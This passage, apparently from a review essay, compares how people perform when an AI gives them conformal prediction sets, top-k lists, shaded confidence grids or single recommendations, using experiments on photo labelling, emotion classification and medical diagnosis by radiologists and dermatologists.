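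With well-tuned sets, people were thus about 9 to 14 percentage points more accurate than they were unaided, but at most about five points more accurate than the AI. In De Toni and colleagues' simulation with the same kind of photographs, simulated people using the best conformal sets were 91.9% accurate, about six points better than the AI. The simulation used more calibration photographs and adjusted the AI's scores, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference fits the earlier finding that simulated people choose better than real ones. The best result in the experiment may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of 120 cut-offs using the same photographs on which they measured its accuracy.

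This experiment is the closest empirical test of sets against a forced single label. Both conditions use the same model and photographs, and the single label is the shortest set. As in the simulations, though, a forced single label amounts to the AI deciding alone, so the experiment does not show how sets would compare with a recommendation that people may reject.

The data could help answer that question. In the free-choice version, a question whose set held only one label also had an "Other" option, so the label was a recommendation that the participant could override. The published curves combine these answers with answers to longer sets, because each cut-off produces sets of many sizes. Analysing the single-label questions alone would give the accuracy of overridable recommendations on all the photographs. This would not fully replace a new experiment, since people who had seen longer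 sets on other questions might have taken a single label as a sign that the AI was confident.

### What happens when sets are empty

In the graph by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, accuracy returns to the unaided 76% as α approaches 1, because nearly every set is empty and people may then choose from all 16 labels. That end of the graph therefore does not represent a forced single label.

No cut-off on the graph gives exactly one label for every photograph. If every set contained at least the top label, coverage would be at least 84.8%, the AI's accuracy. Any system with lower coverage must therefore leave some sets empty, which happens once α is much above 15%, while other sets may still hold two or three labels. Once the cut-off exceeds a score of 0.5, no set can have more than one label, because only one label can score that high. The AI then decides the photographs on which it is confident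 and people decide the rest without help, which is the older kind of deferral, based on the AI's confidence alone.

The sets in the 2024 paper on harm by Straitouri and colleagues always include the top label, so their range includes a forced single label for every photograph. This makes them better suited to a comparison with single answers than the version with empty sets, which mixes in unaided decisions. Those decisions could raise accuracy, if people are good at the photographs that are hard for the AI, or lower it.

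### People who would have been right alone

Straitouri and colleagues reanalysed the experiment to estimate how often forced choice made people miss an answer they would otherwise have got right. They found some of this harm at every setting except the one that always shows all the labels. In a parallel analysis with five image classifiers and simulated choices, the most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1% of cases.

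Sets can limit harm, meaning right answers that become wrong, more than a forced single label can. If removing wrong labels never causes harm, it can occur only when the correct label is not shown. A forced single label is wrong in 15.2% of cases in this experiment, so it could harm at most 15.2% of answers. For sets with 95% coverage, the limit is 5%. If people were right on 76% of the cases where the correct label is missing, as they were overall, the rates would be about 12% and 4%. The real rates are probably lower, because photographs that mislead the AI tend to be hard for people as well.

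The estimates depend on that assumption about wrong labels, which nobody can test directly because a person can answer a question for the first time only once. Straitouri and colleagues also tried a weaker, testable assumption that shorter sets containing the truth are at least as easy on average. This allows shorter sets to turn some right answers wrong, as long as they turn at least as many wrong answers right. Under this assumption, the earlier estimate becomes a minimum, and the maximum is often far higher. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that forced sets harm some people than it is for any particular rate of harm.

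### When people may leave the set

Forced choice was more accurate than free choice at all the competitive values of α. To explain this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that, under free choice, participants found the truth outside a set that had missed it less often than they answered wrongly when the set contained it. The second count is too broad, because it includes wrong labels chosen from within the set, which forced choice also permits. But the accuracy figures imply that participants lost more right answers by going outside sets that contained the truth than they gained by finding the truth when the set had missed it.

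Giacchetta and colleagues provide newer evidence on free choice. They first combined the free-choice answers, given with sets that had a 95% coverage target, with unaided answers from an earlier study of the same photographs. Accuracy was much higher with the sets (85%) than without help (about 77%), but practically the same as the AI's 84.8% on the larger collection.

The two groups came from separate studies, so differences between them could have affected the comparison. Giacchetta and colleagues checked this with the questions that displayed all 16 labels, which give no hint about the answer. People were right on 77.1% of those questions and on 76.5% of the same photographs without any display. The result also supports the containment argument's premise that people who see every label do about as well as they would unaided.

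The researchers then ran two new experiments with 545 people in total. Each participant classified either 20 noisy photographs, with prediction sets as help, or 20 emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with a single AI label as help. Help was available for at most 6 or at most 14 of the 20 items. Some participants decided when to ask for it. For the others, an algorithm offered it where past answers suggested that it would reduce errors. All participants could answer as they liked and received no feedback on their accuracy.

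With the photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the algorithm decided whether to show help and 77% when they decided for themselves, a statistically significant difference. With the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. These results don't show whether sets are better than single labels, because nobody chose between the two formats or was randomly assigned one for the same task. Comparing the photograph results with the email results doesn't answer that question either, because the tasks differ in too many other ways, including the number of possible labels (16 for photographs and two for emails).

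In a further calculation, Giacchetta and colleagues compared a set with a single answer on the same photographs. They took the participants for whom the algorithm decided, and replaced their answers with the AI's own prediction on every item where they had received help. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 80% to 82%, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), so letting the AI decide those cases would have been at least as good as letting people choose freely with a set. Participants had help with about half of the photographs on average, so the two-point difference amounts to roughly four points on those photographs. On the emails, where people saw a single label they could reject, the same replacement raised accuracy significantly, from 82% to 85%, so there too people did worse with help than the AI would have done on its own.

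The experiment suggests one reason for this. When the algorithm offered help with the photographs, 91% of people's answers were in the set. If those sets met their 95% coverage target, at least 4% of answers were outside a set that contained the correct label. For the emails, people followed the AI's label 85% of the time when it came unasked and 96% when they had requested it. An answer can match any of several labels in a set but only one recommendation, so the higher figure for sets (91%) than for unasked single labels (85%) does not mean that people trust sets more.

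### One highlighted answer or sixteen shaded ones

Another way to show alternatives is to display every label and shade each one according to the AI's confidence. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) compared this display with a single answer. Their 135 participants each labelled 192 photographs with varying amounts of noise, again with 16 possible labels. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and learned the true label. About half saw only the AI's top answer, highlighted in green. The others saw a grid of all 16 labels in which darker green meant higher confidence.

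The researchers also varied the AI's accuracy by using three versions of the same image classifier: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant worked with only one version. The table shows the effect of the shaded grid relative to the single highlighted answer in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.

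| AI's accuracy | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than people's | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Similar to people's | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| Higher than people's | 14% higher | 30% lower |

The effects on accuracy are modest. If people were right 75% of the time with the single answer, the shaded grid would lower this to about 70% with the weakest AI and raise it to about 77% with the strongest. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 10% to 36% for the reduction in the odds of a correct answer and from 2% to 28% for the increase. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the analysis accounted for noise in the photographs but the paper mentions no adjustment for differences between participants. With only 20 to 24 people per group, a few unusually good or careless labellers could shift the result by a few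 points.

The shaded grid made people more willing to follow the weakest AI. They changed their first answers more often, and their final answers were worse. With the strongest AI, they changed their answers less often and did better. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the strongest AI's confidence levels helped people judge when to keep their own answer, while the weakest AI's misled them. The weakest AI did have the least reliable confidence levels, but because unreliable confidence levels and low accuracy went together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

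The shaded grid resembles a prediction set in that only one label stands out when the AI is confident and several do when it is unsure. But the grid gives people more information than a set because it also ranks the labels and shows how far apart their scores are. The experiment therefore added both alternatives and confidence, and a third group that saw the top answer with its confidence level would have shown which made the difference. An unranked set might have done less damage with the weakest AI by hiding the misleading scores, or it might have suggested just as many wrong labels.

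*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, compared the shaded grid with no help, which the later experiment did not do. In the earlier experiment, 132 people classified photographs in alternating blocks with and without the grid. The grid improved accuracy with all three versions of the AI, including the one that was worse than people. Together, the two experiments suggest that a shaded grid from a weak AI is better than no help but worse than a single highlighted answer from the same AI.

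Participants in both experiments saw the true label after every photograph, so they could learn how much to trust the AI. The 2022 paper gives this feedback and people's familiarity with everyday objects as likely reasons why its participants used the advice well. Doctors and others who learn much later, or never, whether they were right may find it harder to use the extra information.

All these experiments with photographs used classifiers that are weak by the standards of 2026. Several used VGG-19, a network design published in 2015, and added enough noise to bring its accuracy close to that of people. When a model's top label is right 99% of the time, alternatives can prevent errors in at most one case in a hundred. Results from a model that is right 65% or 85% of the time apply best to tasks on which today's systems are still about that accurate.

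## Experiments comparing sets with top-k lists

Like a prediction set, a top-k list offers alternatives to the AI's first choice, so comparing the two tests whether varying the number of labels from case to case helps. Two experiments with lay people made this comparison in 2024. In one, people were more accurate with sets than with lists on all three tasks. In the other, sets gave the best results on some images and the worst on others, and the overall difference was small. The sets in the first experiment were shorter than the lists and had about the same coverage, while those in the second were usually longer and often had much higher coverage. This explains much of the disagreement between the results.

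### Three tasks with matched coverage

Cresswell and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and design and recruited 450 people online, 150 for each of three tasks. In the first task, people named everyday objects in photographs taken from awkward angles, each shown for 0.22 seconds. In the second, they chose the emotion in a Reddit comment. In the third, they said what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as an athlete or a political party. The emotion task had 10 possible labels, and the other two had 20 each. In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the AI's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set.

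All the possible labels stayed on the screen, and participants could pick any of them. A sentence such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" appeared above the list or set, and participants saw neither scores nor the AI's ranking. This wording encourages people to apply average coverage to a single case, but it was used for both lists and sets. Participants learned the right answer after every case and earned a bonus for accuracy.

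The lists always had three labels, while the sets averaged 1.68 labels for objects, 2.49 for emotions and 1.82 for names. The sets contained the correct label slightly less often than the lists on all three tasks, by between 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points, so higher coverage cannot explain the sets' results.

| Task | Sets against lists | Lists against no help | Sets against no help |
|---|---|---|---|
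| Objects | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p < 0.001, d = 0.8 |
| Emotions | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p < 0.001, d = 0.8 | p < 0.001, d = 1.0 |
| Names | p = 0.0008, d = 0.7 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 | p < 0.001, d = 1.0 |

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among participants. In the emotion task, a d of 0.4 corresponds to a gap of 3.7 percentage points (59.1% with sets, 55.4% with lists). The p-values are one-sided because the researchers had predicted that sets would do better. Two-sided values would be about twice as large but would still be below 0.05 for all three comparisons between sets and lists.

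Cresswell and colleagues departed from their registered plan in two ways. They replaced a collection of tweets with the Wikipedia sentences after finding that many of the tweets were not in English, and they used t-tests instead of an analysis of variance. Neither change seems likely to have produced an advantage that appeared in three tasks.

Prediction sets did not consistently make people faster. People classified names much faster with sets than with lists or without help. On the other two tasks, the differences in time were not statistically significant, and in the emotion task people without help were fastest.

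The trial tested only lists of three labels. A list of two would have left out the true label more often but shown fewer wrong ones, and nobody knows how people would have done with it. The trial therefore shows that sets can beat a longer list with the same coverage, but not that they can beat every list. The simulations on CIFAR-10H compared the sets with the best list of any length.

### Why one-label sets matter most

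Cresswell and colleagues sorted the answers of all three groups by the size of each case's conformal set, which exists whether or not anyone sees it. Even people without help were more accurate on cases where the set had one label, so largely the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. On these one-label cases, people who saw the set did better than people with lists or no help, and their lead was larger than on cases with longer sets.

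A three-label list always includes at least two wrong labels, even when the AI is almost certain. A one-label set removes them and also shows the person that the AI is confident. On unclear cases, a set may not have this advantage. The sets in the emotion task averaged 2.49 labels. If three in ten had held one label, the others would have averaged 3.1, slightly more than the list's three.

To test the effect of length, the researchers recruited 50 more people for the emotion task and gave them less carefully tuned sets, which had the same coverage target but averaged 2.77 labels. Accuracy was 56.9%, between the 59.1% for the original sets and the 55.4% for the lists. People did about equally well with both versions on sets of the same size, but the less tuned version produced fewer one-label sets, on which people were most accurate. These results are consistent with an effect of length but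 do not prove one, because each average has a standard error of more than one point and the 2.2-point gap between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

In a second additional test, the researchers replaced the original model for the object photographs, which was right 83.3% of the time, with one that was right 61.1% of the time. Coverage fell by a similar amount for lists and sets, but people with sets gained much more from the better model than people with lists. The better model produced more one-label sets, while the lists had three labels with either model.

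With an even more accurate model, nearly every set would have one label, making it a single recommendation that people may override. The trial had no group that always received a single recommendation, so it's unclear whether the sets' advantage over lists came from offering alternatives when the AI was unsure or mostly from giving one answer when it was sure.

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of the sets also helps people judge when to trust the display. They point out that people chose a label from the set about as often as its stated coverage warranted, but chose from the lists one to three percentage points more often than the stated coverage warranted. This evidence is weak. In the emotion task, the stated coverage for lists was 92%, but the lists contained the truth in 94.4% of test cases, and people chose from them 94% of the time. People can also match the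 stated coverage on average and still reject the display in the wrong cases.

### A thousand labels and damaged photographs

The second experiment had many more labels to choose from. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people, in four groups of 150, to label photographs from the ImageNet challenge, which has 1,000 categories. These do not fit on a screen, so participants could type a word or browse a tree of categories to find a label. One group had no help, one saw the AI's top label with its score, one saw the top ten labels with their scores, and one saw a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%. The set listed its labels in the AI's order but without scores.

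Each person labelled 16 photographs and earned 25 cents for every right answer. Four of the photographs were ordinary, and the researchers had corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost. They had calibrated the sets only on ordinary photographs, so the coverage guarantee did not extend to the corrupted ones.

Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. Each group gave about 2,400 answers, and chance alone often produces a two-point gap between groups of that size. All three displays raised accuracy by more than 20 points, probably in part because they supplied category names, such as dog breeds, that participants might not have known.

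The participants did not value sets more than the other displays, whereas those in Babbar and colleagues' experiment trusted sets more. When asked what they would pay to use the same display in another round, they offered an average of $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.70 for the top label. Each amount was nearly twice the extra money the display had earned them.

The overall averages conceal large differences between kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues divided the photographs into easy and hard ones for the AI, and then split each group by the length of the set. These are the results for the corrupted photographs:

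| | Easy | Hard, shorter sets | Hard, longer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average labels in a set | 17 | 30 | 91 |
| Coverage of the top label | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Coverage of the top ten | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Coverage of the sets | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with the top label | 89.6% | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Accuracy with the top ten | 85.7% | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Accuracy with sets | 79.5% | 45.1% | 51.1% |

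On easy photographs, people shown prediction sets were the least accurate. On hard photographs with shorter sets, they were the most accurate, and people without help were right only 23.6% of the time. On hard photographs with longer sets, which had about 90 suggestions, people with sets were much more accurate than people with the other displays but no more accurate than people without help, who were right 52.2% of the time.

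All three displays contained the correct label for every easy photograph, so the ten-point gap between sets and the top label must reflect how people used them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the missing scores put the sets at a disadvantage. They argue that the sets averaged five labels, fewer than the ten on the list. But five is the average for only half of these photographs, and sets for the other half averaged 28. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the paper, gives the average for all of them as about 17 in her blog post *conformal prediction and people* (2024). The sets' length may explain their poor result just as well as the missing scores do.

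On ordinary photographs, the displays differed less. Accuracy was 73% with sets, 74% with the top label and 76% with the top ten. Sets may have helped on the hard photographs for which they were fairly short, with eight labels on average. There, people were right 74.2% of the time with sets, 64.5% with the top ten and 55.6% with the top label, although the uncertainty intervals for sets and the top ten overlap. When sets for hard ordinary photographs averaged 52 labels, accuracy with sets was only 52.8%. (The paper's discussion of these results gives the average sizes as 2.6 and 19.5, which are the figures for easy photographs.)

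Zhang and colleagues also measured how far people's answers were from the correct category in the category tree, where confusing two breeds of dog is a smaller error than confusing a dog with a truck. On the hard ordinary photographs whose prediction sets were shorter, answers averaged 1.5 steps away with sets, 1.8 with either of the other displays and 2.4 without help. This measure mostly ranked the displays as accuracy did. A set that leads to a near miss might still be useful for a purpose such as sorting photographs into broad groups.

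A designer cannot use these results to decide when to show a set, because the division into easy and hard depends on the true label, which is unknown for a new photograph. A photograph counted as easy if the AI gave its true label a score of at least about 0.49, so the easy photographs were in effect those the AI got right, and the hard ones were mostly those it got wrong. A designer who had to choose one display for all the corrupted photographs would get 63% accuracy with sets and 59% with either alternative.

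### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the two experiments is that only Cresswell and colleagues gave the sets and lists the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues fixed the list at ten labels, so its coverage fell to 60% and then to 20% on the hard corrupted photographs, while the sets grew longer and still contained the true label in 90% of cases.

The formula for free choice gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. For the hard corrupted photographs with shorter sets, if people found a true label missing from the display as often as people without help did, 23.6% of the time, then within-set accuracy was about 45% for the top-ten lists and 47% for the sets. People chose about equally well from the two displays, so nearly all of the sets' nine-point lead came from their higher coverage.

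On the hard photographs with longer sets, the lists made people less accurate. The lists contained the correct label for only two of these ten photographs. On the other eight, people with lists were right at most 38% of the time (30.1/80), assuming they always got those two wrong. People without help were right at least 40% of the time (32.2/80), assuming they always got those two right. The true gap is probably much wider, since neither assumption is plausible. Seeing ten wrong labels thus seems to have led people away from correct answers they would have given alone.

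Part of the reason may be that people who saw several suggestions searched less. About 60% of participants who saw only the top label reported using the tree of categories to find a better match, compared with roughly a quarter of those who saw lists or sets. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, participants could choose a label that wasn't suggested without searching for it, because every label was already on the screen.

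The second difference is that Cresswell and colleagues' sets were shorter than their lists on average, while Zhang and colleagues' sets were longer, averaging about 34 labels across the photographs that participants saw, compared with ten for the lists. On the ordinary photographs, Zhang and colleagues' lists contained the correct label slightly more often than the sets (97.5% against 95%) with about half as many labels. The sets had neither of their usual advantages on these photographs, and people did slightly worse with them.

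The sets were so long partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the photographs. Of the 25,000 ordinary photographs in their pool, 56% had a set with at most one label. They limited these cases because a one-label set is almost the same as a single recommendation, and they drew half of their photographs from the groups with longer sets. This was a reasonable way to study how people use sets with many labels, but it removed many of the cases where sets had helped people most in the other experiment. The results therefore probably understate how well sets would do on an unselected sample of photographs.

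For the corrupted photographs, the selection had the opposite effect. Among the photographs participants saw, the sets contained the correct label for 95% and the top-ten lists for 70%. Across the whole pool of photographs with the same five kinds of corruption, the averages were about 80% and 70%. If the gap in coverage had been ten points instead of 25, the sets' four-point lead in accuracy might well have been smaller or absent.

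Hullman concludes that the experiment is most informative when a designer expects the coverage of sets to fall more slowly than that of lists as conditions change, and doubts that designers would usually have good reason to expect this. The pool supports that doubt, because the coverage of the sets ranged from 91% with one kind of blur to 72% with another, and a designer who had calibrated only on clear photographs would not have known which to expect.

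The last main difference is whether participants saw scores. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, only the sets conveyed any confidence, through their length. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the lists came with scores and the sets did not. About half of the list users who said they trusted the AI's predictions reported relying on high scores. Neither experiment compared sets with scored lists at equal coverage, which would be the fairest test of whether people need sets.

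### Follow-up studies and unequal benefits

Two later studies from Cresswell's group examine who benefits from prediction sets. Neither includes a top-k list, but both provide more evidence on the effect of set length. For the first, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues recruited 600 new people for three new tasks. Participants identified the occupation of a person in a photograph, the occupation described in a short biography, or the emotion in a voice recording.

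One group in each task had no help, and the other three saw different kinds of set, all with a coverage target of about 90%. The first was the usual conformal set. The second used a separate cut-off for each age group or gender, to equalise coverage across them. The third, called average-k, used one cut-off on the scores, set to give a chosen average length. Its sets vary in size like conformal sets but lack the formal guarantee.

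Most kinds of set helped with most groups of cases, which supports the earlier finding that sets are better than no help. The average-k sets improved accuracy about as much as the conformal ones. For voice recordings, average-k sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 30% for male speakers and 32% for female speakers, compared with 36% and 34% for conformal sets. So people seem to benefit from well-chosen sets of varying length with or without a formal guarantee.

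The benefits were unequal, however, and equalising coverage made them more unequal. In the photograph task, the usual conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for pictures of younger people and 8% for pictures of older people. With equal coverage, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. The fall was not statistically significant on its own, but the gap between the most and least helped groups widened in all three tasks.

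The AI was less accurate on pictures of older people, so raising their coverage required longer sets, while sets for younger people could become shorter. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average length between age groups grew from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Across the tasks and kinds of set, groups gained more when their sets were shorter and more often had a single label. Differences in coverage had no similar relationship with the gains. The correlation covers only nine combinations of task and method, but it agrees with the earlier analysis of one-label sets.

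Cresswell and colleagues conclude that length affects people's accuracy more than coverage does. This holds for the range they studied, where coverage stayed fairly close to 90%. But coverage mattered a great deal in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where it fell as low as 20% for lists.

The second follow-up, *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), replaces people with language models. It gave models such as GPT-4o-mini five kinds of conformal set on the same three tasks and a fourth, predicting incomes. In all four tasks, gains were more equal across groups when set lengths were more equal, and less equal when coverage was more equal. One method designed to limit set size produced the longest sets in three of the tasks, and it improved accuracy less than the other methods did.

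The models reproduced the direction of the human results but not their size. For biographies, equalising coverage increased the gap in benefit between men and women from 12% to 33% when people made the decisions, but only from 6.9% to 8.1% with a language model. For voice recordings, the gap rose from 1% to 28% with people and from 11% to 79% with a model. Liu and colleagues present their method as a way to decide which experiments to run with people, at a cost of as little as a dollar for 60,000 answers. A model's answers are especially poor evidence about long sets, because fatigue from reading them does not affect a model's answers.

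### People with help compared with the AI alone

People can be more accurate with prediction sets than with top-k lists and still be less accurate than the AI alone. In the original emotion task, people with sets were right 59.1% of the time, while the AI's top label was right 67.2% of the time. Accepting the top label every time would have raised participants' accuracy by about eight percentage points, but the display didn't show which label that was.

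Most of the participants' errors occurred when the set contained the right emotion. The sets included it in 91.8% of cases, but participants answered correctly in 59.1%, so they picked it from at most 64% of the sets that included it (59.1/91.8). For lists, the corresponding limit is 59%. The labels may explain some of the errors. For the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the set was admiration, approval and optimism, and the right answer was optimism, though approval seems just as reasonable. The AI had learned from thousands of comments labelled for the same collection, while participants had 20 practice cases and the feedback they received along the way.

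In the task with names from Wikipedia, people in every group also did worse than the AI, which was right 91.1% of the time. The task with object photographs was the only one where all three groups, including the people without help, did better than the AI, which was right 83.3% of the time. People with sets also did significantly better than those without help, so sets achieved complementarity on this task. The evidence for lists is weaker, because their advantage over no help was not statistically significant (p = 0.1).

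People had one advantage in the object task, because the AI, a version of the 2021 model CLIP, had not been trained on this collection of photographs. Its accuracy varied widely from one object to another. It did poorly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people tended to do worse on those objects with sets than without help. For several objects on which the AI was better than people, such as backpacks and candles, people with sets sometimes did better than either the AI or people alone. The task as a whole can therefore show complementarity even when the AI's help does harm in some categories.

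Zhang and colleagues' results also depend on the kind of image:

| Photographs | AI alone | No help | Top label | Top ten | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Corrupted | 52% | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

On corrupted photographs, people shown any of the three displays did better than both the AI and people without help, and those shown prediction sets did best. The choice of photographs probably did not create this result, because the AI was more accurate on the selected corrupted photographs than on the full pool of them, where it was right only about 43% of the time.

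The experiment understated the AI's accuracy on ordinary photographs because half of those it used were chosen to be hard for the AI. The AI's accuracy was 73% on the selected photographs, compared with 82.5% on the whole ordinary pool. A more typical mixture would include more photographs that the AI already labels correctly, on which people can only lose accuracy by disagreeing. People shown the top label or the top ten beat the AI by one to three points in the experiment, but with a typical mixture that lead would probably disappear. People shown sets only equalled the AI, so they would probably fall behind it.

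## Studies with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far have been online recruits paid to label everyday photographs. Doctors might respond differently. They often have information the AI lacks, so they have more to gain from choosing among several candidates, but they may also be more confident in their own answers and ignore any help. The available studies with professionals are all in medicine, and most compare one display with no help, so they cannot show which display is best. Two studies compare displays directly. One found no clear difference between a single diagnosis and a list of five, and the other had no single-diagnosis group. No published experiment seems to have tested clinicians making decisions with conformal sets.

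### One diagnosis against a list of five

The most direct evidence comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words. A control group had no AI help, and three groups saw output from GPT-4, a language model first released in 2023. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

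| Format | Accuracy of the AI | Average length | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 63 words | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 209 words | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | 189 words | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The single diagnosis scored 2.5 points higher than the list. The intervals in the table suggest a margin of error of about 6.5 points on that difference, so either format could be better. The trial had about 25 radiologists per group and would have needed nearly 90 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

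The list was also barely more accurate than the single answer. It contained the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, and the single answer was right in 15, so even radiologists who always picked the right diagnosis when it was listed would have gained only one case over those who always accepted the single answer. The list's first entry was right in only 13 cases, so anyone who took the top suggestion would have done worse with the list. The answers differed because Spitzer and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, and GPT-4 gave different answers to different prompts. In one case, a woman had uveal melanoma, a tumour of the eye, which had spread. The single answer suggested a melanoma of the eye as the likely source. The list offered metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, pseudotumor, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, but no melanoma.

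A fairer test would use the top item on the same list as the single answer. But the trial is realistic in one respect, because asking a chatbot for a list instead of a single answer changes the content of its output as well as the layout.

After adjusting for decision time and the lengths of the AI's output and the radiologists' answers, Spitzer and colleagues found that the list group did 4.8 points worse than the group without AI. This result is hard to interpret because the adjustment removes part of the effect that the trial was meant to measure. A list of five justified diagnoses is necessarily longer than one diagnosis, and the control group had no AI output.

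The reasoning format did significantly better than both the single diagnosis and the list. It also gave only one answer, so the information given with an answer may matter more than the number of answers. But the AI was right in one more case with this format than with the plain single diagnosis, which could explain part of the format's 7.2-point lead.

### Probabilities for seven skin conditions

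An older and larger study compared displays for skin cancer diagnosis. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, of whom 56% were board-certified dermatologists and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They classified photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven conditions, in batches of 28 with four examples of each condition. For every photograph they first answered alone and then answered again with one of four kinds of help:

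- the AI's probability for each of the seven conditions;
- the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant;
- similar photographs with known diagnoses, which the AI had retrieved;
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each condition.

The AI's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The human raters' shares also helped, but the malignancy probability and the similar photographs did not. A doctor cannot tell from a malignancy probability which of several malignant conditions a patient has, so the result partly shows that the kind of help should match the question being asked.

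The seven probabilities form a top-k list with scores, where k is the number of labels, so coverage is 100%. They also show the AI's top diagnosis and how much more probable it is than the others. Because the study had no group that saw only the top diagnosis, the 13-point gain could come entirely from seeing that diagnosis.

When the raters changed their first diagnosis, they almost always switched to the AI's top choice. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's top choice, it was usually one that the AI ranked second or third. They switched more often when the AI gave its top choice a much higher probability than it gave their diagnosis. The doctors thus seem to have used the alternatives mainly to check their own answers. An unranked prediction set would hide the gap in probabilities that they responded to.

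Confident experts gained nothing from the probabilities (−0.7 points), while unsure experts gained 13.4 points. The least experienced raters changed their answers most often, in 26.0% of cases compared with 14.7% for the experts.

Individual raters reached 77.0% accuracy with the AI's help, about the same as the AI alone, which averaged 77.7% over the seven conditions. For individual raters, then, the figures do not support the claim in the paper's summary that good AI support beats both the AI and physicians alone. Combining the AI's probabilities with the pooled answers of several raters did beat the AI, at 81.0%, but this takes more people per case.

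Seeing all seven probabilities did not keep raters from being misled by a faulty AI. In a further experiment with 155 raters, Tschandl and colleagues altered some outputs so that a random wrong condition had the highest probability and the true condition, though still shown, had a lower one. The median gain of 9.5% with normal output became a median loss of 6.3%, and raters at every level of experience were susceptible.

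### Ten suggested labels for clinical notes

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), four medical school graduates and 14 medical students in their third or fourth year marked medical terms in patients' notes and matched each term to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. The paper calls all 18 participants "clinicians". Later researchers have cited the study as evidence that a subset of options is better than a single option, but it did not test this.

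In the first stage, five people had to search for every concept themselves. Six others saw ten suggested concepts whenever they marked a term, and the suggestions included a right one 83% of the time. The remaining seven saw the same suggestions, but Levy and colleagues had removed the right concept from some lists, which lowered coverage to 73%. People who saw suggestions could also search for other concepts. The median share of terms that people both found and matched correctly was 80% with the full lists and 76% in each of the other two groups. The difference between full lists and no lists was not statistically significant. Labeling was clearly faster, with the median time per term falling from six seconds to three.

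In the second stage, the system filled in one label for many of the terms in advance. Everyone still had the ten suggestions, so this stage compared a list plus a single answer with a list alone. People accepted over 99% of the filled-in labels that were fully correct, but the median person also accepted 17% of the wrong ones unchanged. People were also less thorough with the terms the system had left blank. The median person marked 58% of these, compared with 74% for people without filled-in labels. Levy and colleagues conclude that suggesting labels has little downside, whether as a list or as a single prediction, so their conclusion does not favor lists over single predictions.

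The first stage is more useful for showing what people did when the list left out the right answer. For terms that the suggestion algorithm handled badly on its own, people noticed the problem and searched in more than 80% of cases, and did about as well as people without a list. But when Levy and colleagues removed a right answer that the algorithm would normally have found, people searched less often (73%) and got only 53% of these terms right, compared with 76% for people without suggestions. Some chose a related concept instead, such as "ultrasonography" when the note referred to an echocardiogram.

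Letting people choose answers outside the set therefore helps when the correct answer is missing only if they suspect that it is missing, and they may not suspect this when a conformal set is short. However, the groups were very small, and labelling terms in a note has none of the consequences of a diagnosis.

### Diagnosis lists compared with other help or none

Three randomised trials compared people who had a tool that lists possible diagnoses with people who did not. The most recent, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), tested AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis. Twenty clinicians worked through 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians read each case and first wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and standard medical references, while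 the other could also use AMIE.

| | Right diagnosis listed first | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians before any help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search and references | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

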